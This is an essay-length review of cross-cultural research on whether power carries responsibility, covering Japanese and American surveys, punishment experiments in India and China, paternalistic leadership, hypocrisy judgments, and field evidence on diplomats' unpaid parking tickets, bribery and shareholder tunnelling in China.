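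In a survey of 2,443 Japanese and 2,232 Americans, higher-ranking people in both countries chose more self-oriented qualities. Higher-ranking Japanese also chose slightly more other-oriented qualities (a coefficient of 0.09), while higher-ranking Americans chose slightly fewer (−0.05). The survey also asked whether people had ever supervised others at work, a closer measure of power than education. Japanese supervisors chose a few more other-oriented qualities than other Japanese (0.08), but American supervisors did not differ from other Americans. This fits the idea that power carries more responsibility in Japan, though supervising explained less than 1% of the variation in the Japanese answers.

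The researchers then extended the analysis to 85,296 people in 60 nations, using education as the only measure of rank. More educated people generally chose more self-oriented qualities. For other-oriented qualities, the result depended on the region:

- In China, Hong Kong, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, which share a Confucian tradition, more educated people chose more of them.
- In the United States, Australia and New Zealand, which the researchers call Frontier cultures, more educated people chose fewer.
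- In the other six regions, including Europe and Latin America, education made no significant difference.

The United States is therefore a poor stand-in for the West, and Japan for collectivist societies in general. Miyamoto and colleagues trace the two patterns to Confucian teaching about the duties of superiors and to the individualism of settlers. This explanation is plausible, but three Frontier countries are very little evidence for a claim about history, and they also share a language and much else.

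The differences are small, too. In the Confucian group, each step up a nine-point education scale added 0.035 of a quality, so going from no schooling to a university degree would add about 0.28 out of a possible four. In the Frontier group, it would subtract about 0.36.

More surprisingly, people in the Confucian group chose the fewest other-oriented qualities of any region, 1.80 on average compared with 2.06 in the Frontier group. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that even university graduates in the Confucian group chose slightly fewer than Frontier graduates, about 1.9 compared with 2.0. So educated East Asians put more weight on these qualities than less educated East Asians do, but not more than educated Americans or Australians.

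The question's format may also have affected the results. People could choose only five qualities, so an American who picked independence, imagination, self-expression and hard work had room for just one more. She might leave out unselfishness even if she valued it as much as anyone.

The qualities people want children to learn are also only indirectly related to what they think power is for. Learning obedience prepares a child to follow authority rather than exercise it, and "a feeling of responsibility" might mean doing homework without a reminder.

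Gobel and Miyamoto cite fieldwork in Japan which found that elite schools and colleges emphasized group cohesion and the responsibilities it brings more than lower-ranking ones did. This fits the World Values Survey, where the difference between Japan and the United States was larger for education than for income or supervising others. If future managers hear more about responsibility at school than future factory workers do, some of what looks like an effect of rank may be an effect of schooling. Students at an elite school could also learn both that they have duties to others and that they belong at the top.

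### Japanese men with many subordinates

A much older survey measured power better. *The Psychological and Economic Effects of Traditional and of Economically Peripheral Job Settings in Japan* (Schooler and Naoi, 1988) uses interviews with 629 employed men in and around Tokyo in 1979 and 1980. It measures each man's rank by how many people were under his direct or indirect authority.

Men of higher rank had more self-esteem and also scored higher on "idea conformity". Gobel and Miyamoto take this as evidence that high-ranking Japanese men combine self-orientation with other-orientation. But as Miyamoto and colleagues describe the finding, these men believed that their opinions matched those of their relatives, friends and country, which is different from adjusting their opinions to other people's. For example, a director whose subordinates never dare to contradict him may believe that everyone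 agrees with him.

Schooler and Naoi also report two findings that fit the idea of caring leaders less well. Higher-ranking men in Japan were more authoritarian and conservative, which wasn't true in the United States. Their morality was also more legalistic and relied less on a sense of personal responsibility. Such a man might never cheat on his expenses, because the rules forbid it, yet see nothing wrong with humiliating a subordinate if no rule forbids that. The men in the survey seem to identify with their group and its rules, which doesn't necessarily mean they look after the people below them.

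Schooler and Naoi conclude that rank affects outlook, but they assume in their statistical model that outlook doesn't affect rank. Companies may instead have promoted men who already conformed. The survey is also more than 45 years old and included no women.

### Leaders' attention and other people's choices

Miyamoto and Wilken (2010) avoided the problem of who gets promoted by assigning rank themselves. According to Gobel and Miyamoto, participants acted as leader or follower in a communication task, then did a visual task that measured whether their attention was analytic (focused on the main object) or holistic (taking in the surroundings). In a photograph of a street, for instance, an analytic viewer might notice only the red car in the middle, while a holistic viewer might also notice the rain and the people waiting for a bus.

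European Americans who had been leaders paid attention more analytically than those who had been followers, but Japanese leaders paid attention just as holistically as Japanese followers.

Gobel and Miyamoto think that analytic attention helps people pursue their own goals, while holistic attention helps them fit in with others. They cite research in which people who paid more attention to context also aligned their behaviour more closely with another person's. However, noticing the background of a picture is very different from noticing that a colleague is upset.

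The leader's role didn't make the Japanese participants any more holistic. Jinkyung Na and colleagues (2016) found something similar when they showed people choices that conflicted with their own preferences. Higher-status Americans were less likely than lower-status Americans to adjust to other people's choices, but status made no difference among Asians. The difference among Americans disappeared when the researchers first prompted people to think of themselves as connected to others.

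These experiments suggest that rank doesn't make East Asians less attentive to others, but they don't show that it makes them more attentive. The evidence for that comes from what people say about themselves and from the figures on money for parents.

### Does rank add concern for others?

Gobel and Miyamoto nevertheless conclude that high rank in East Asia brings concern for others as well as for oneself. They theorize that high-ranking people everywhere have the resources to pursue their own goals, while culture affects which other goals they pursue. Confucian teaching values both personal achievement and obligations to others. A Japanese executive could therefore be just as ambitious as an American one and also feel that he must find a new post for a subordinate whose department is closing.

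If Miyamoto and colleagues are right, we should expect powerful people in Japan to be concerned for others as well as themselves, but no less self-interested than powerful people in the United States. In most of their results, rank was more strongly linked to self-orientation than to other-orientation, even in Japan. The two motives are compatible when helping the team also helps the executive, but they conflict when he can save his bonus by dismissing ten people. Abuse is most likely in conflicts like this, and none of the surveys tested which motive people then act on.

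The theory also allows for two ways that high-ranking people could end up more considerate. The first is selection, in which groups give rank to people who fit their ideals. Gobel and Miyamoto cite research in which Japanese election candidates with warmer-looking faces were more likely to win, while in the United States more competent-looking candidates tended to win. In a study of more than 2,300 people in 19 countries, people who followed norms seemed more powerful in more collectivist countries, and people who broke them seemed more powerful in more individualist ones.

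In the second route, a high position changes the person who holds it through other people's expectations and workplace customs. For example, Japanese superiors and subordinates often go to drinking parties called *nomikai*, where juniors can complain without openly challenging the hierarchy. A manager who hears complaints every month has more chances to respond to them.

If Japanese companies simply promote considerate people, a course on duty for American managers won't have the same effect, but changing whom American companies promote might.

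A more basic problem is that Gobel and Miyamoto define other-orientation very broadly. They include enforcing norms and protecting people's reputations, so they can interpret even a superior's anger or punishment as a service to the group. Sometimes it may be, but if both kindness and punishment count as concern for others, it's hard to say what behavior by a high-ranking person would disprove the theory.

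### The health of high-ranking Japanese men

In Western countries, higher-ranking people are usually healthier. Gary Sherman and colleagues (2012), for example, found that American leaders had lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol than people who weren't leaders. But high rank might be bad for people's health if it brings heavy duties. Laboratory studies give this idea some support, because responsibility made powerful people's bodies respond less favourably to a task.

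The Japanese evidence is mixed. Gobel and Miyamoto cite research linking Japanese managers' long hours to stress and unhealthy habits. They also cite a survey of over 9,000 Japanese workers in which those with higher-status jobs had a greater sense of meaning but worse physical health, including trouble sleeping. But Kawakami, Haratani and colleagues (2004), in *Occupational Class and Exposure to Job Stressors among Employed Men and Women*, analysed questionnaires from 16,444 men and 3,078 women at nine Japanese companies. In their sample, managers and professionals had more control over their work than people in lower-class jobs and faced similar demands. The harmful combination of high demands and low control was more common in the lower-class jobs.

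Researchers also took blood samples and blood-pressure readings from some participants in the two midlife surveys that Miyamoto and colleagues used, including 976 white Americans and 382 Japanese. They combined inflammation, blood pressure and cholesterol into one measure of health risk. American men who placed themselves higher on the community ladder had lower risk, but Japanese men who did so had higher risk. Women's placement on the ladder was not significantly linked to their risk in either country.

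The Japanese men who placed themselves higher were also less willing to lower their aspirations when things went badly, which partly explained their higher risk. The researchers think these men couldn't give up their duties to others. But the questions were about lowering one's expectations in general, so the men may just have been ambitious. Only 168 of the Japanese participants were men. The countries also didn't differ in this way when the researchers looked at education and occupation instead of the ladder, so the result is about men who feel that they rank highly, who may not have much power.

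Deaths are harder to misreport than stress. Koji Wada and colleagues (2012) studied death rates among Japanese men of working age from 1980 to 2005. Rates fell steadily in most occupations, but among managers and professionals they began to rise in the late 1990s, when Japan was in a long economic slump. Suicides also rose most in this group. Japanese managers were expected to take responsibility long before then, so that expectation can't explain the timing by itself. It may help explain why the slump hit managers so hard, since a man who feels responsible for his staff may suffer more when he has to dismiss them. But managers may also have feared losing their own jobs.

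## Duty that includes punishment: authority in China, India and Japan

A boss who feels a strong duty to her team may fine a worker for slacking because she thinks his colleagues deserve protection, while a boss who cares less may ignore it. So if people in Asian societies connect power with responsibility, high rank might make them punish more. Ko Kuwabara and colleagues found this pattern in *Status Decreases Dominance in the West but Increases Dominance in the East* (2016), which compared Americans with people in India and China.

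### Rank and punishment in a team game

In the first experiment, 60 Americans and 72 Indians thought they were joining an online study of virtual teams. The Association for Psychological Science's *Power and Punishment* describes the steps:

1. Participants took a short test of leadership aptitude and answered questions about collectivism.
2. Each became the "monitor" of two workers, who were really a computer program that behaved the same way every time.
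3. Some monitors learned that their leadership score had won them the role, which gave them high status. The rest learned that they got it by chance and had the same rank as the workers.
4. In each round, the workers divided their hours between a team project and personal projects that benefited only themselves.
5. The monitor could take away a small part of a worker's earnings for spending too much time on personal projects.

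High-status Americans punished less often than equal-status Americans, while high-status Indians punished more often than equal-status Indians. About 200 students in the United States and China then played a similar game in university laboratories. High status again made the Americans punish less, but it made the Chinese students punish more.

All the monitors in the first experiment had the same power to cut pay, so the result reflects differences in status, not power. In the second, feeling respected affected how inclined high-status people were to punish, but it had opposite effects in the two countries.

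The high-status monitors had also just heard that they had a talent for leadership, though, so they may have done whatever they thought good leaders do. Perhaps the Americans thought that good leaders persuade people, while the Indians thought that good leaders enforce the rules. That would still be a cultural difference, but it would concern good leadership rather than what a high rank permits or requires. The first experiment was also small, with only about 30 Americans in each condition, but the pattern appeared again in a larger sample and a different Asian country.

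In a final experiment with only Asian Americans, the effect of status on how much participants punished depended on whether the researchers had reminded them of their Asian or their American identity. This fits Oyserman's view that situations bring cultural ideas to mind, although the experiment relied on priming.

Kuwabara explains the results in Columbia Business School's *Power Plays* (2016). He thinks Westerners see status as something other people grant, so respected managers avoid punishing people for fear of losing that respect. In most Asian cultures, he argues, status comes with a person's place in an established hierarchy, and high-ranking people dominate others to maintain that hierarchy, "not for personal ends". But the article also says that Asian managers punished people to gain more status and respect, which is a personal end.

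If Kuwabara is right that the Americans were lenient to protect their own standing, their leniency wasn't especially noble either. We can't tell from the number of fines alone which monitors cared more about the workers.

### How a fine can help the team

Punishing free-riders, people who leave the work to others, can make everyone better off. In an invented example, two workers have ten hours each. An hour on a personal project earns the worker 1 cent, while an hour on the team project earns 1.5 cents, split equally between the two workers.

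| What they do | First worker earns | Second worker earns |
|---|---|---|
| Both work on the team project | 15 | 15 |
| Only the second works on the team project | 17.5 | 7.5 |
| Both work on personal projects | 10 | 10 |

Each worker earns more by choosing a personal project, whatever the other does. But if both do this, they get 10 cents each instead of the 15 they would get by both choosing the team project. If the monitor takes 3 cents from anyone who works on a personal project, a worker who leaves the team project to the other gets 14.5 cents instead of 17.5, and each gets 7 instead of 10 if neither works on it. The team project now pays more whatever the other worker does, so even a worker who resents the threat of a fine may earn more because of it.

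Some researchers call punishment altruistic when the punisher also gives something up. The monitors in Kuwabara's second experiment also played the game, so they may have punished free-riders partly to raise their own earnings. The first experiment gives better evidence about a sense of duty, because its monitors only supervised.

People don't always approve of those who punish, even when the punishment helps the group. In *Cultural Universals and Cultural Differences in Meta-Norms about Peer Punishment*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2017) showed 1,420 students in eight countries animations in which four triangles took turns collecting circles. One triangle grabbed all the remaining circles, and then either one other triangle or the whole group confronted it. Students in every country found the punishment more appropriate when it came from the group. Those in the United States, the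 Netherlands, Sweden and Japan viewed punishers fairly negatively, while those in China, Russia, Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates were more neutral. A second study, with 1,183 students and a punishment that restored what the offender had taken, had largely similar results.

Eriksson and colleagues suggest that someone who punishes an equal seems to overstep their authority. High rank could remove this objection, which may be why the Indian and Chinese monitors punished more when they held a high rank. This doesn't explain why high rank made Americans punish less.

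The Japanese students' answers also make it unlikely that East Asians simply approve of punishment more than Westerners do. In a game between partners described in *Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection*, Americans paid more to punish than Japanese participants did, although the difference wasn't significant among those whose partner had let them down. The effect of rank in hierarchical societies is therefore probably not just to let people act on a general taste for punishment.

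A sense of duty should also make people help those who suffer from someone else's selfishness. In *Cultural Individualism–Collectivism and Third‐Party Punishment and Compensation*, Ye and Wang (2025) found that Chinese participants were more willing than Americans to both punish offenders and compensate victims in realistic legal scenarios. Kuwabara's monitors could only punish. If they could also have given extra pay to workers whose partners had taken advantage of them, we would know more about whether high-ranking monitors were looking after the team or just asserting themselves.

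Good intentions don't guarantee that punishment works. A boss may sincerely believe that fines help the team when they only make people resentful. The review *Punishment* describes an analysis of experiments in 18 societies, in which the threat of punishment increased cooperation more in wealthy, high-trust societies than in poorer, low-trust ones. It also found signs that journals had favoured studies in which punishment worked.

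### Anger in Japan and the United States

An angry outburst is harder to defend as a service to the group than a fine for free-riding. Park, Kitayama and colleagues (2013), in *Social Status and Anger Expression*, used the same Tokyo survey in which higher-ranking people described themselves as more considerate, together with answers from 1,054 Americans. The survey asked how often people did things like slamming doors or saying nasty things when they were angry. The researchers correlated the answers with two measures of rank:

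| Measure of rank | Correlation with expressing anger, Japan | Correlation with expressing anger, United States |
|---|---|---|
| Education and occupation | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Self-rated standing in the community | −0.02 | −0.10 |

In Japan, people with more education and better jobs expressed more anger, while in the United States, people who placed themselves lower in their community expressed more anger. Each result depends on a different measure of rank and disappears when the other measure is used, so the two findings aren't quite opposites.

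The links are also weak. Rank accounts for about 2% of the variation in anger in Japan and 1% in the United States. Americans expressed slightly more anger overall, and a rough calculation suggests that fairly high-ranking Japanese expressed about as much as the average American.

Frustration helped explain the American result, since people who felt they ranked low were more frustrated. In Japan, authority over decisions at work helped explain why people of high rank expressed more anger. Park, Kitayama and colleagues argue that Japanese culture discourages most people from showing anger but gives those at the top the privilege of showing it. However, their questions about authority included how often people had a choice over their own tasks, so someone could score highly without having power over anyone. The survey also didn't record who the anger was aimed at, so some high-ranking people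 may have been expressing it towards their families.

Gobel and Miyamoto think that high-ranking people in Japan may express anger because their role includes maintaining the hierarchy. The review *Culture and Business* instead suggests that hierarchical, group-minded cultures grant high-ranking people privileges and let them enjoy dominating others. The second interpretation seems closer to what the survey measured, because a leader who slams a door doesn't obviously help the group. But Gobel and Miyamoto also cite a finding that Japanese people are less likely than Americans to agree that power lets you show any emotion you want. Perhaps many Japanese people tolerate anger from their superiors without thinking that superiors are entitled to it.

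### Authority with fatherly care

Someone can both care for subordinates and lose his temper with them. Researchers call one such combination paternalistic leadership, which Gobel and Miyamoto, quoting an earlier definition, describe as joining "strong discipline and authority with fatherly benevolence". It has three parts:

- **Benevolence:** the leader takes an interest in subordinates' personal and family lives, for example by visiting a clerk's sick mother.
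- **Morality:** the leader sets a good example, for example by never charging a private dinner to the company.
- **Authoritarianism:** the leader demands obedience, for example by refusing to let anyone contradict him in a meeting.

Researchers often trace this style to Confucian ideas about the duties attached to a person's role. *Psychometric properties of the Chinese Responsibility Scale in university students* explains that Confucians think of responsibility as part of a person's relationships and character, rather than mainly as obedience to an outside rule. In the *Great Learning*, a classic text, responsibility widens as a person first cultivates himself, then manages his family, then governs the state, and finally brings peace to the world. On this view, governing a country well requires the same virtues as running a household well.

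In the *Analects*, a collection of sayings attributed to him, Confucius warns that people ruled by punishments will try to avoid them but have no sense of shame. He wanted rulers to lead by moral example instead.

In the book that bears his name, the later Confucian thinker Mencius asked King Xuan of Qi what a man should do if he left his wife and children in a friend's care and came home to find them cold and hungry. The king said the man should break with the friend. Mencius then asked what should happen if the whole kingdom was badly governed, and the king changed the subject. Elsewhere in the book, Mencius said that killing the tyrant Zhou was not the murder of a king, because Zhou had destroyed benevolence and so no longer deserved the title.

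In principle, a Confucian ruler could forfeit his right to rule, but ordinary subjects had little say in this. Mencius spoke of a bad ruler being removed by ministers from the royal family, not by farmers. Imperial governments also drew on Legalism, a rival school that recommended strict laws and heavy punishments, so the authoritarian part of paternalistic leadership isn't purely Confucian.

Confucian teaching can't fully explain Kuwabara's results, because high status also made people punish more in India, which has no significant Confucian tradition. Acceptance of hierarchy within groups, which Kuwabara emphasizes, better explains the results in both countries.

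### How subordinates fare

According to Gobel and Miyamoto, employees in India tend to be more satisfied with their jobs when their leaders are more paternalistic, but the two are not linked in the United States. Japanese employees also tend to view paternalistic leadership favourably, especially its benevolence. In one study they cite, people in Japan expected leaders to attend to subordinates' personal needs and socialize with them after work.

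This doesn't show that employees like the authoritarian part. If a manager visits his clerk's sick mother and forbids anyone to contradict him, the clerk may be satisfied because of the visit and in spite of the rule. Researchers have to measure the three parts separately to find out whether employees like the authoritarian one.

Some evidence suggests that people value a leader's ability to punish. Gobel and Miyamoto describe a study in which working adults imagined having either a dominant leader or a prestigious one, meaning someone respected for their skill. The Japanese participants, but not the Americans, felt more secure about their workplace under the dominant leader, because they thought such a leader could stop free-riding. This supports the idea that a strict boss can protect diligent workers from lazy ones. But everyone in the study could imagine being a diligent worker, and people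 may feel differently about a strict boss who punishes them.

Abusive supervision, such as ridiculing subordinates or raging at them, is a harsher kind of authority that usually makes them feel worse. Gobel and Miyamoto cite research in which it did not reduce subordinates' well-being in China, because Chinese employees emphasized the difference in power between themselves and their leaders.

The abuse may still have done harm. An employee who has never had a polite boss may not be disappointed by a rude one, but may still work and sleep better under a kind one. The explanation also has little to do with duty. If employees put up with ridicule because the boss is so far above them, they are accepting his rank rather than recognizing that he cares about them.

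A 1985 experiment by Michael Bond and colleagues, described by Eriksson and colleagues, shows how rank can excuse bad behaviour. Students in Hong Kong and the United States read about a company meeting in which one person insulted another. Both groups found the insult most acceptable when a manager aimed it at his own assistant, and this pattern was stronger in Hong Kong. The insult followed a disagreement, not an act of selfishness, so it didn't protect the group from a free-rider. A manager's responsibility for his assistant seems to have made insulting that assistant more acceptable.

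### Can subordinates hold a leader to his duties?

On one interpretation, duty restrains power because subordinates can invoke it. If a manager says that his company is a family, a clerk whose father is dying can ask for a month's leave, and the manager will look insincere if he refuses. On the other, duty makes power look legitimate and protects it from challenge. When the same clerk asks to be paid for her overtime, the manager can reply that family members help each other without pay.

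Research on blame cited by Gobel and Miyamoto provides some evidence for the first reading. Managers in Japan are more likely than managers in the United States to be held responsible for an organization's failures, even those they weren't directly involved in. A manager who expects this has a reason to watch what happens below him. But he is blamed for the organization's failures, and he can deliver excellent results while humiliating his staff. He may even drive them harder because he'll take the blame if they fail.

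For subordinates to invoke a leader's duties, people also have to mind when he breaks them. Dong, van Prooijen and colleagues (2022), in *Culture, Status, and Hypocrisy*, ran two experiments on this with 1,374 Americans and Chinese. In the second, participants judged people who did things like driving drunk or smoking in public places. Some of these people had preached against the very thing they did, while others had preached about something else. The researchers also varied how much respect and how much power they had. Participants rated the behaviour from 1 to 7, with higher numbers meaning that it was more acceptable:

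| Who judged whom | Preached about something else | Preached against what they did |
|---|---|---|
| Americans judging highly respected people | 3.14 | 2.55 |
| Chinese judging highly respected people | 2.67 | 2.96 |
| Americans judging people with little respect | 2.57 | 2.93 |
| Chinese judging people with little respect | 2.80 | 2.90 |

Americans were harder on respected people who broke their own rules, while Chinese participants were slightly easier on them. This was partly because Americans thought respected hypocrites had preached for selfish reasons, while Chinese participants were more willing to believe that they meant well. For instance, a man who has driven drunk may warn others against it because he regrets it.

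This favours the second reading, since a leader who talks about duty has less to fear if people excuse him for ignoring it. But the Chinese participants weren't lenient towards respected people in general. When the preaching had nothing to do with the misdeed, they rated the behaviour of respected people as less acceptable than Americans did. In the first experiment, a research director or an intern falsified data. Learning that the culprit had condemned such conduct made Chinese participants more lenient towards both, so their leniency there didn't depend on high rank.

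In the second experiment, power itself made no significant difference to these judgments, so a boss whom people fear but don't respect might not get the same benefit of the doubt. None of the misdeeds involved abusing subordinates. Dong and colleagues caution that people might react differently to worse acts, such as physical harm.

*Responsible powerholders may preserve the status quo* (2025) is the most direct study of whether believing that leaders are responsible protects hierarchy. It surveyed 87 people in Hong Kong, 109 in Poland and 107 in the United States, then a representative sample of 978 Americans. Participants rated how much powerful people in their country, such as judges, teachers and managers, used power to enrich themselves and how much they took responsibility for others. Participants also rated modernizing aims for society, such as gender equality, human rights and less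 poverty, and conventional aims, such as a strong military, religion and respect for authority.

In all three places, people who saw the powerful as responsible gave more support to the conventional aims. People who saw the powerful as selfish gave more support to the modernizing aims in Hong Kong and the United States, but not significantly more in Poland. The results didn't fit the opposite possibility the researchers had considered, that anger at selfish elites would push people towards populism and traditional values.

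The researchers suggest that responsible leaders ease the pressure for equality, which could help explain why wealthy East Asian societies have stayed hierarchical. They acknowledge it is just as plausible that people who like hierarchy think better of those at the top. In the larger American sample, once the researchers accounted for authoritarian attitudes and support for group inequality, people who saw the powerful as responsible were also more supportive of the modernizing aims. This suggests that much of the apparent link between seeing the powerful as responsible and resisting change comes from people's politics.

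Believing that leaders act responsibly is also different from believing that they should. A Hong Kong student who thinks that officials owe the public honest service may be especially angry with officials who enrich themselves. In the survey, she would count as someone who sees the powerful as selfish, even though she wants change because she sees power as a duty. To separate the two beliefs, researchers would have to ask both what leaders owe people and whether they deliver it, and then see who is willing to complain.

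Few people seem to believe that the powerful are responsible. Participants in every sample, including Hong Kong, rated the powerful as more selfish than responsible, and the gap among the 978 Americans was large (5.61 against 3.46 on a seven-point scale). *My general manager is warmer than department manager* describes research in Confucian cultures in which people more readily inferred cold traits than warm ones from the behaviour of someone called "the leader". A duty can't do much to legitimize leaders if most people think they neglect it, though it may give people grounds for complaint.

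Wąsiel's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Culturally Sensitive Psychology of Social Hierarchy*, includes the three-culture study and another of 18,096 people from 70 countries. On average, people gave more respect to those they saw as powerful, and this link was stronger when they thought the powerful cared about others. It was especially strong in Confucian Asia, Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa, but absent in Western and post-Soviet countries. This fits both readings, because leaders who want respect have a reason to care for people, and leaders who get it may find their position easier to defend.

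Wąsiel also found that people who placed themselves lower in society saw the powerful as less responsible and more selfish. These people depend most on a leader's sense of duty, and they may be judging from experience. A headmaster, for example, can be considerate to a surgeon whose child attends his school and still treat the school's cleaners badly.

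## Corruption outside the laboratory: parking fines, bribes and company owners

Officials who abuse their power usually have far more to gain than the participants in these experiments, and they try to hide what they do. If a sense of duty keeps powerful people honest, there should be less corruption where more people see power as a duty. Researchers who study corruption in the field rarely ask officials what they think power is for, so their studies test this prediction only indirectly.

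### Diplomats who didn't have to pay

Fisman and Miguel (2007), in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, studied diplomats at the United Nations in New York. Until late 2002, these diplomats could park almost anywhere because, although the city could ticket their cars, diplomatic immunity protected them from punishment for not paying.

This made the city a natural experiment, a situation that happens to create the comparison a researcher would want. Countries that tolerate corruption often also punish it less, so it's usually hard to tell whether norms or penalties keep officials honest. In New York, officials from 149 countries parked on the same streets and faced no penalties.

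Between November 1997 and the end of 2002, United Nations diplomats in New York City left more than 150,000 parking tickets unpaid, with fines of over $18 million. The most common offence was stopping in a loading zone, which typically meant blocking a driveway or business entrance. Fisman and Miguel think these violations fit a standard definition of corruption, "the abuse of entrusted power for private gain".

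They compared the tickets with an index of corruption in each diplomat's home country, based mostly on surveys of experts and investors. The average country scores about zero, and higher scores mean more corruption:

| Country | Unpaid tickets per diplomat per year, before enforcement | After enforcement | Corruption at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 249.4 | 0.15 | −1.07 |
| Nigeria | 59.4 | 0.44 | 1.01 |
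| Brazil | 30.3 | 0.23 | −0.10 |
| Italy | 14.8 | 0.80 | −1.00 |
| China | 9.6 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| India | 6.2 | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| Singapore | 3.6 | 0.16 | −2.50 |
| South Korea | 0.4 | 0.19 | −0.11 |
| Japan | 0.0 | 0.01 | −1.16 |
| Norway | 0.0 | 0.00 | −2.35 |

Diplomats from more corrupt countries left more tickets unpaid. In Fisman and Miguel's model, a drop in corruption from Nigeria's level to Norway's is associated with about 80% fewer violations. The link held when they took national income into account, so rich countries' ability to pay for parking spaces doesn't fully explain it. It also held for tickets issued late at night and away from the UN, when diplomats were probably not parking for work.

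There were plenty of exceptions, though. Kuwait's diplomats averaged almost five unpaid tickets a week, although Kuwait was less corrupt than average. Before any adjustments, the correlation between corruption at home and tickets per diplomat was only 0.18.

In October 2002, the State Department let the city take away the diplomatic plates of cars with three or more unpaid tickets. Violations fell by over 98%. The absence of enforcement corresponds to about fifty times as many tickets, compared with about five times as many for the difference between Nigerian and Norwegian levels of corruption.

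Norms also seem to have weakened without enforcement. Diplomats broke parking rules more often the longer they stayed in New York, and the proportional increase was largest among those from the least corrupt countries, though they started from a very low level.

Fisman and Miguel considered whether diplomats from honest countries simply feared punishment at home. They searched 504 European news outlets and found only 25 stories about diplomats' parking in New York, few of them about diplomats from the outlet's own country. Diplomats who broke the rules early in their posting didn't leave any sooner than others. These findings make fear of punishment a less likely explanation, but neither check would detect a private warning from an ambassador.

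The parking records don't show what the diplomats thought power was for. A diplomat might pay his tickets because he thinks his position brings duties, because he respects traffic rules, or because he'd be embarrassed not to. The differences between countries also don't match the earlier research on what power means to people. Japanese and South Korean diplomats left very few tickets unpaid, as we'd expect if East Asians connect power with responsibility, but so did Norwegians. Torelli and Shavitt's research suggests that Brazilians should be especially likely to see power as a way to help people, yet Brazil's diplomats averaged 30 unpaid tickets a year. However, that research studied students, who may differ a lot from diplomats.

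*Individual Heterogeneity and Cultural Attitudes in Credence Goods Provision* (2020) found a similar pattern among New York taxi drivers, who have a little power over passengers who don't know the way. It grouped drivers by the national origin of their names. Drivers with names from more corrupt countries took longer detours on trips from LaGuardia airport, where a longer route raises the fare. A difference in corruption as large as that between Nicaragua and Germany corresponded to about a fifth of a mile of extra driving. These drivers didn't take longer detours from JFK, where the fare to Manhattan is fixed, so the detours from LaGuardia weren't simply due to poor navigation.

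### Bribery and responsibility for one's own acts

Mazar and Aggarwal (2011), in *Greasing the Palm*, found that collectivists were more willing to pay bribes, although one might expect the reverse if they feel more responsible for others. The paper first compared 21 countries, using a survey that asked business executives how often foreign companies offered bribes. Companies from more collectivist countries had a worse reputation for bribery, and collectivism accounted for about half of the variation that national wealth did not explain.

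They then ran an experiment to see whether a collectivist outlook could cause bribery:

1. 140 business students read about a trip to the city and circled the pronouns. Half the students had a text full of words like "I" and "mine", and half had one full of words like "we" and "ours".
2. They imagined being a sales agent competing for a contract with a foreign buyer.
3. They chose whether to offer the buyer an unofficial payment, and rated how responsible they felt for what they did.

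Of those who had circled "we" and "ours", 58% offered the bribe, compared with 40% of the others. The two groups thought bribery was about equally wrong, but the first group felt less responsible for their actions, and this statistically explained the difference in how often they offered the bribe. The same gap in responsibility appeared among 47 other students who read the story without having to choose.

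Those 47 students also rated how responsible they felt for other people, and the two groups didn't differ significantly. So someone can feel responsible for other people without feeling responsible for their own actions. A purchasing manager, for example, may worry about his colleagues' jobs but see a bribe as the company's doing rather than his own.

The experiment relied on priming, and circling "we" in a story is a very weak substitute for growing up in a collectivist society. The sales agent, as the one paying the bribe, also had no power over anyone. The person who abuses entrusted power is the one who takes the bribe.

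Cai, Guinote and Kou (2023) tested people who had power. They ran four studies, with 447 participants in total, on attitudes to corruption, abuse of discretion and bribe-taking, including samples from Britain and China. Power was associated with more corruption among individualists and less among collectivists. This is the most direct support for the idea that culture affects whether power corrupts. It needn't contradict Mazar and Aggarwal, since collectivists might become more careful once they are in charge. But the studies averaged about 110 people each, which is small for showing an effect that reverses between groups, and they measured collectivism rather than what people think power is for.

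In one study in *Absolute power leads to absolute corruption?*, Wang and Sun (2016) measured whether people held a personalized or a socialized concept of power, and in two others they tried to bring one of these concepts to mind. The personalized concept went with more self-interested behaviour and more tolerance of corruption, especially corruption by people in high positions, while the socialized concept went with less of both. The result is a little circular, though, because we would expect people with the personalized concept in mind to be more selfish.

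### Company owners and Confucian academies

Some of the best data on actual abuse come from China's stock market. Many Chinese companies have one controlling shareholder, who can use that control to take money from the other shareholders. Researchers call this minority shareholder expropriation, or tunnelling. Suppose someone who owns 40% of a company has it lend him 100 million yuan and never repays the loan. He gains 100 million and loses 40 million through his own shares, while the other shareholders lose the remaining 60 million.

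Du (2015), in *Does Confucianism Reduce Minority Shareholder Expropriation?*, describes the paint company Chongqing Sanxia, whose controlling shareholder had borrowed from the company and not repaid the loans until 2012. When he then proposed to cut the price of new shares from 13.81 yuan to 6.17, the minority shareholders suspected further self-dealing and voted it down.

Du analysed 12,061 yearly records of Chinese companies from 2001 to 2011 and found less expropriation where Confucian influence was stronger. The link was clear in private companies but not statistically significant in state-owned ones. Du suggests this is because the government appoints most leaders of state-owned companies, who are usually Communist Party members and so less likely to take their ethics from Confucius.

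Du measured Confucian influence by how close a company was to historic Confucian sites, such as 51 well-known temples. *Confucianism and corporate fraud* (2021) instead counted the men within 200 kilometres of a company who had passed the highest imperial examination, and found fewer irregularities where there had been more such men. Neither study asked shareholders about Confucius or power.

These measures could easily reflect wealth and education rather than beliefs about duty. A region that built schools and produced scholars centuries ago was probably richer and better educated than others, and it may still be. Its companies might therefore have better accountants and more watchful investors.

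In *Shaped by Confucius*, Gu, Liang and Zhang (2026) used local chronicles to find 1,547 private academies from the Qing dynasty, then counted those within 100 kilometres of each company's headquarters. Companies near more academies paid out more in wages, taxes, interest and donations, and reported more measures to protect workers and suppliers. These links remained after the researchers accounted for education today and for geography and population in the Qing period.

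They also used an instrumental variable, which affects the suspected cause and should affect the outcome only through that cause. They used the distance to the nearest of three academies that the philosopher Zhu Xi founded in the twelfth century. Later academies clustered around these, but Zhu Xi chose the sites for personal reasons and because of his official postings, not because the areas were rich. This strengthens the case for a causal link, but the three academies are all in southern China, so companies near them may share other things, such as strong clans.

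Some of the outcomes are also doubtful signs of virtue. Gu, Liang and Zhang count what a company owes its suppliers as a measure of trust, but a company that pays its bills late would also score well. They interpret higher spending on business entertainment and administration near academies as courtesy, but an expensive dinner for an official could also be a bribe.

They found that a company's behaviour was linked to the number of academies near the company, but not significantly to the number near its chief executive's home town. They conclude that companies treat people well because they'll have to deal with them again and could damage their own reputation, rather than because their leaders have absorbed Confucian values. The link was also weaker in provinces with more developed markets, where companies can rely more on contracts and courts.

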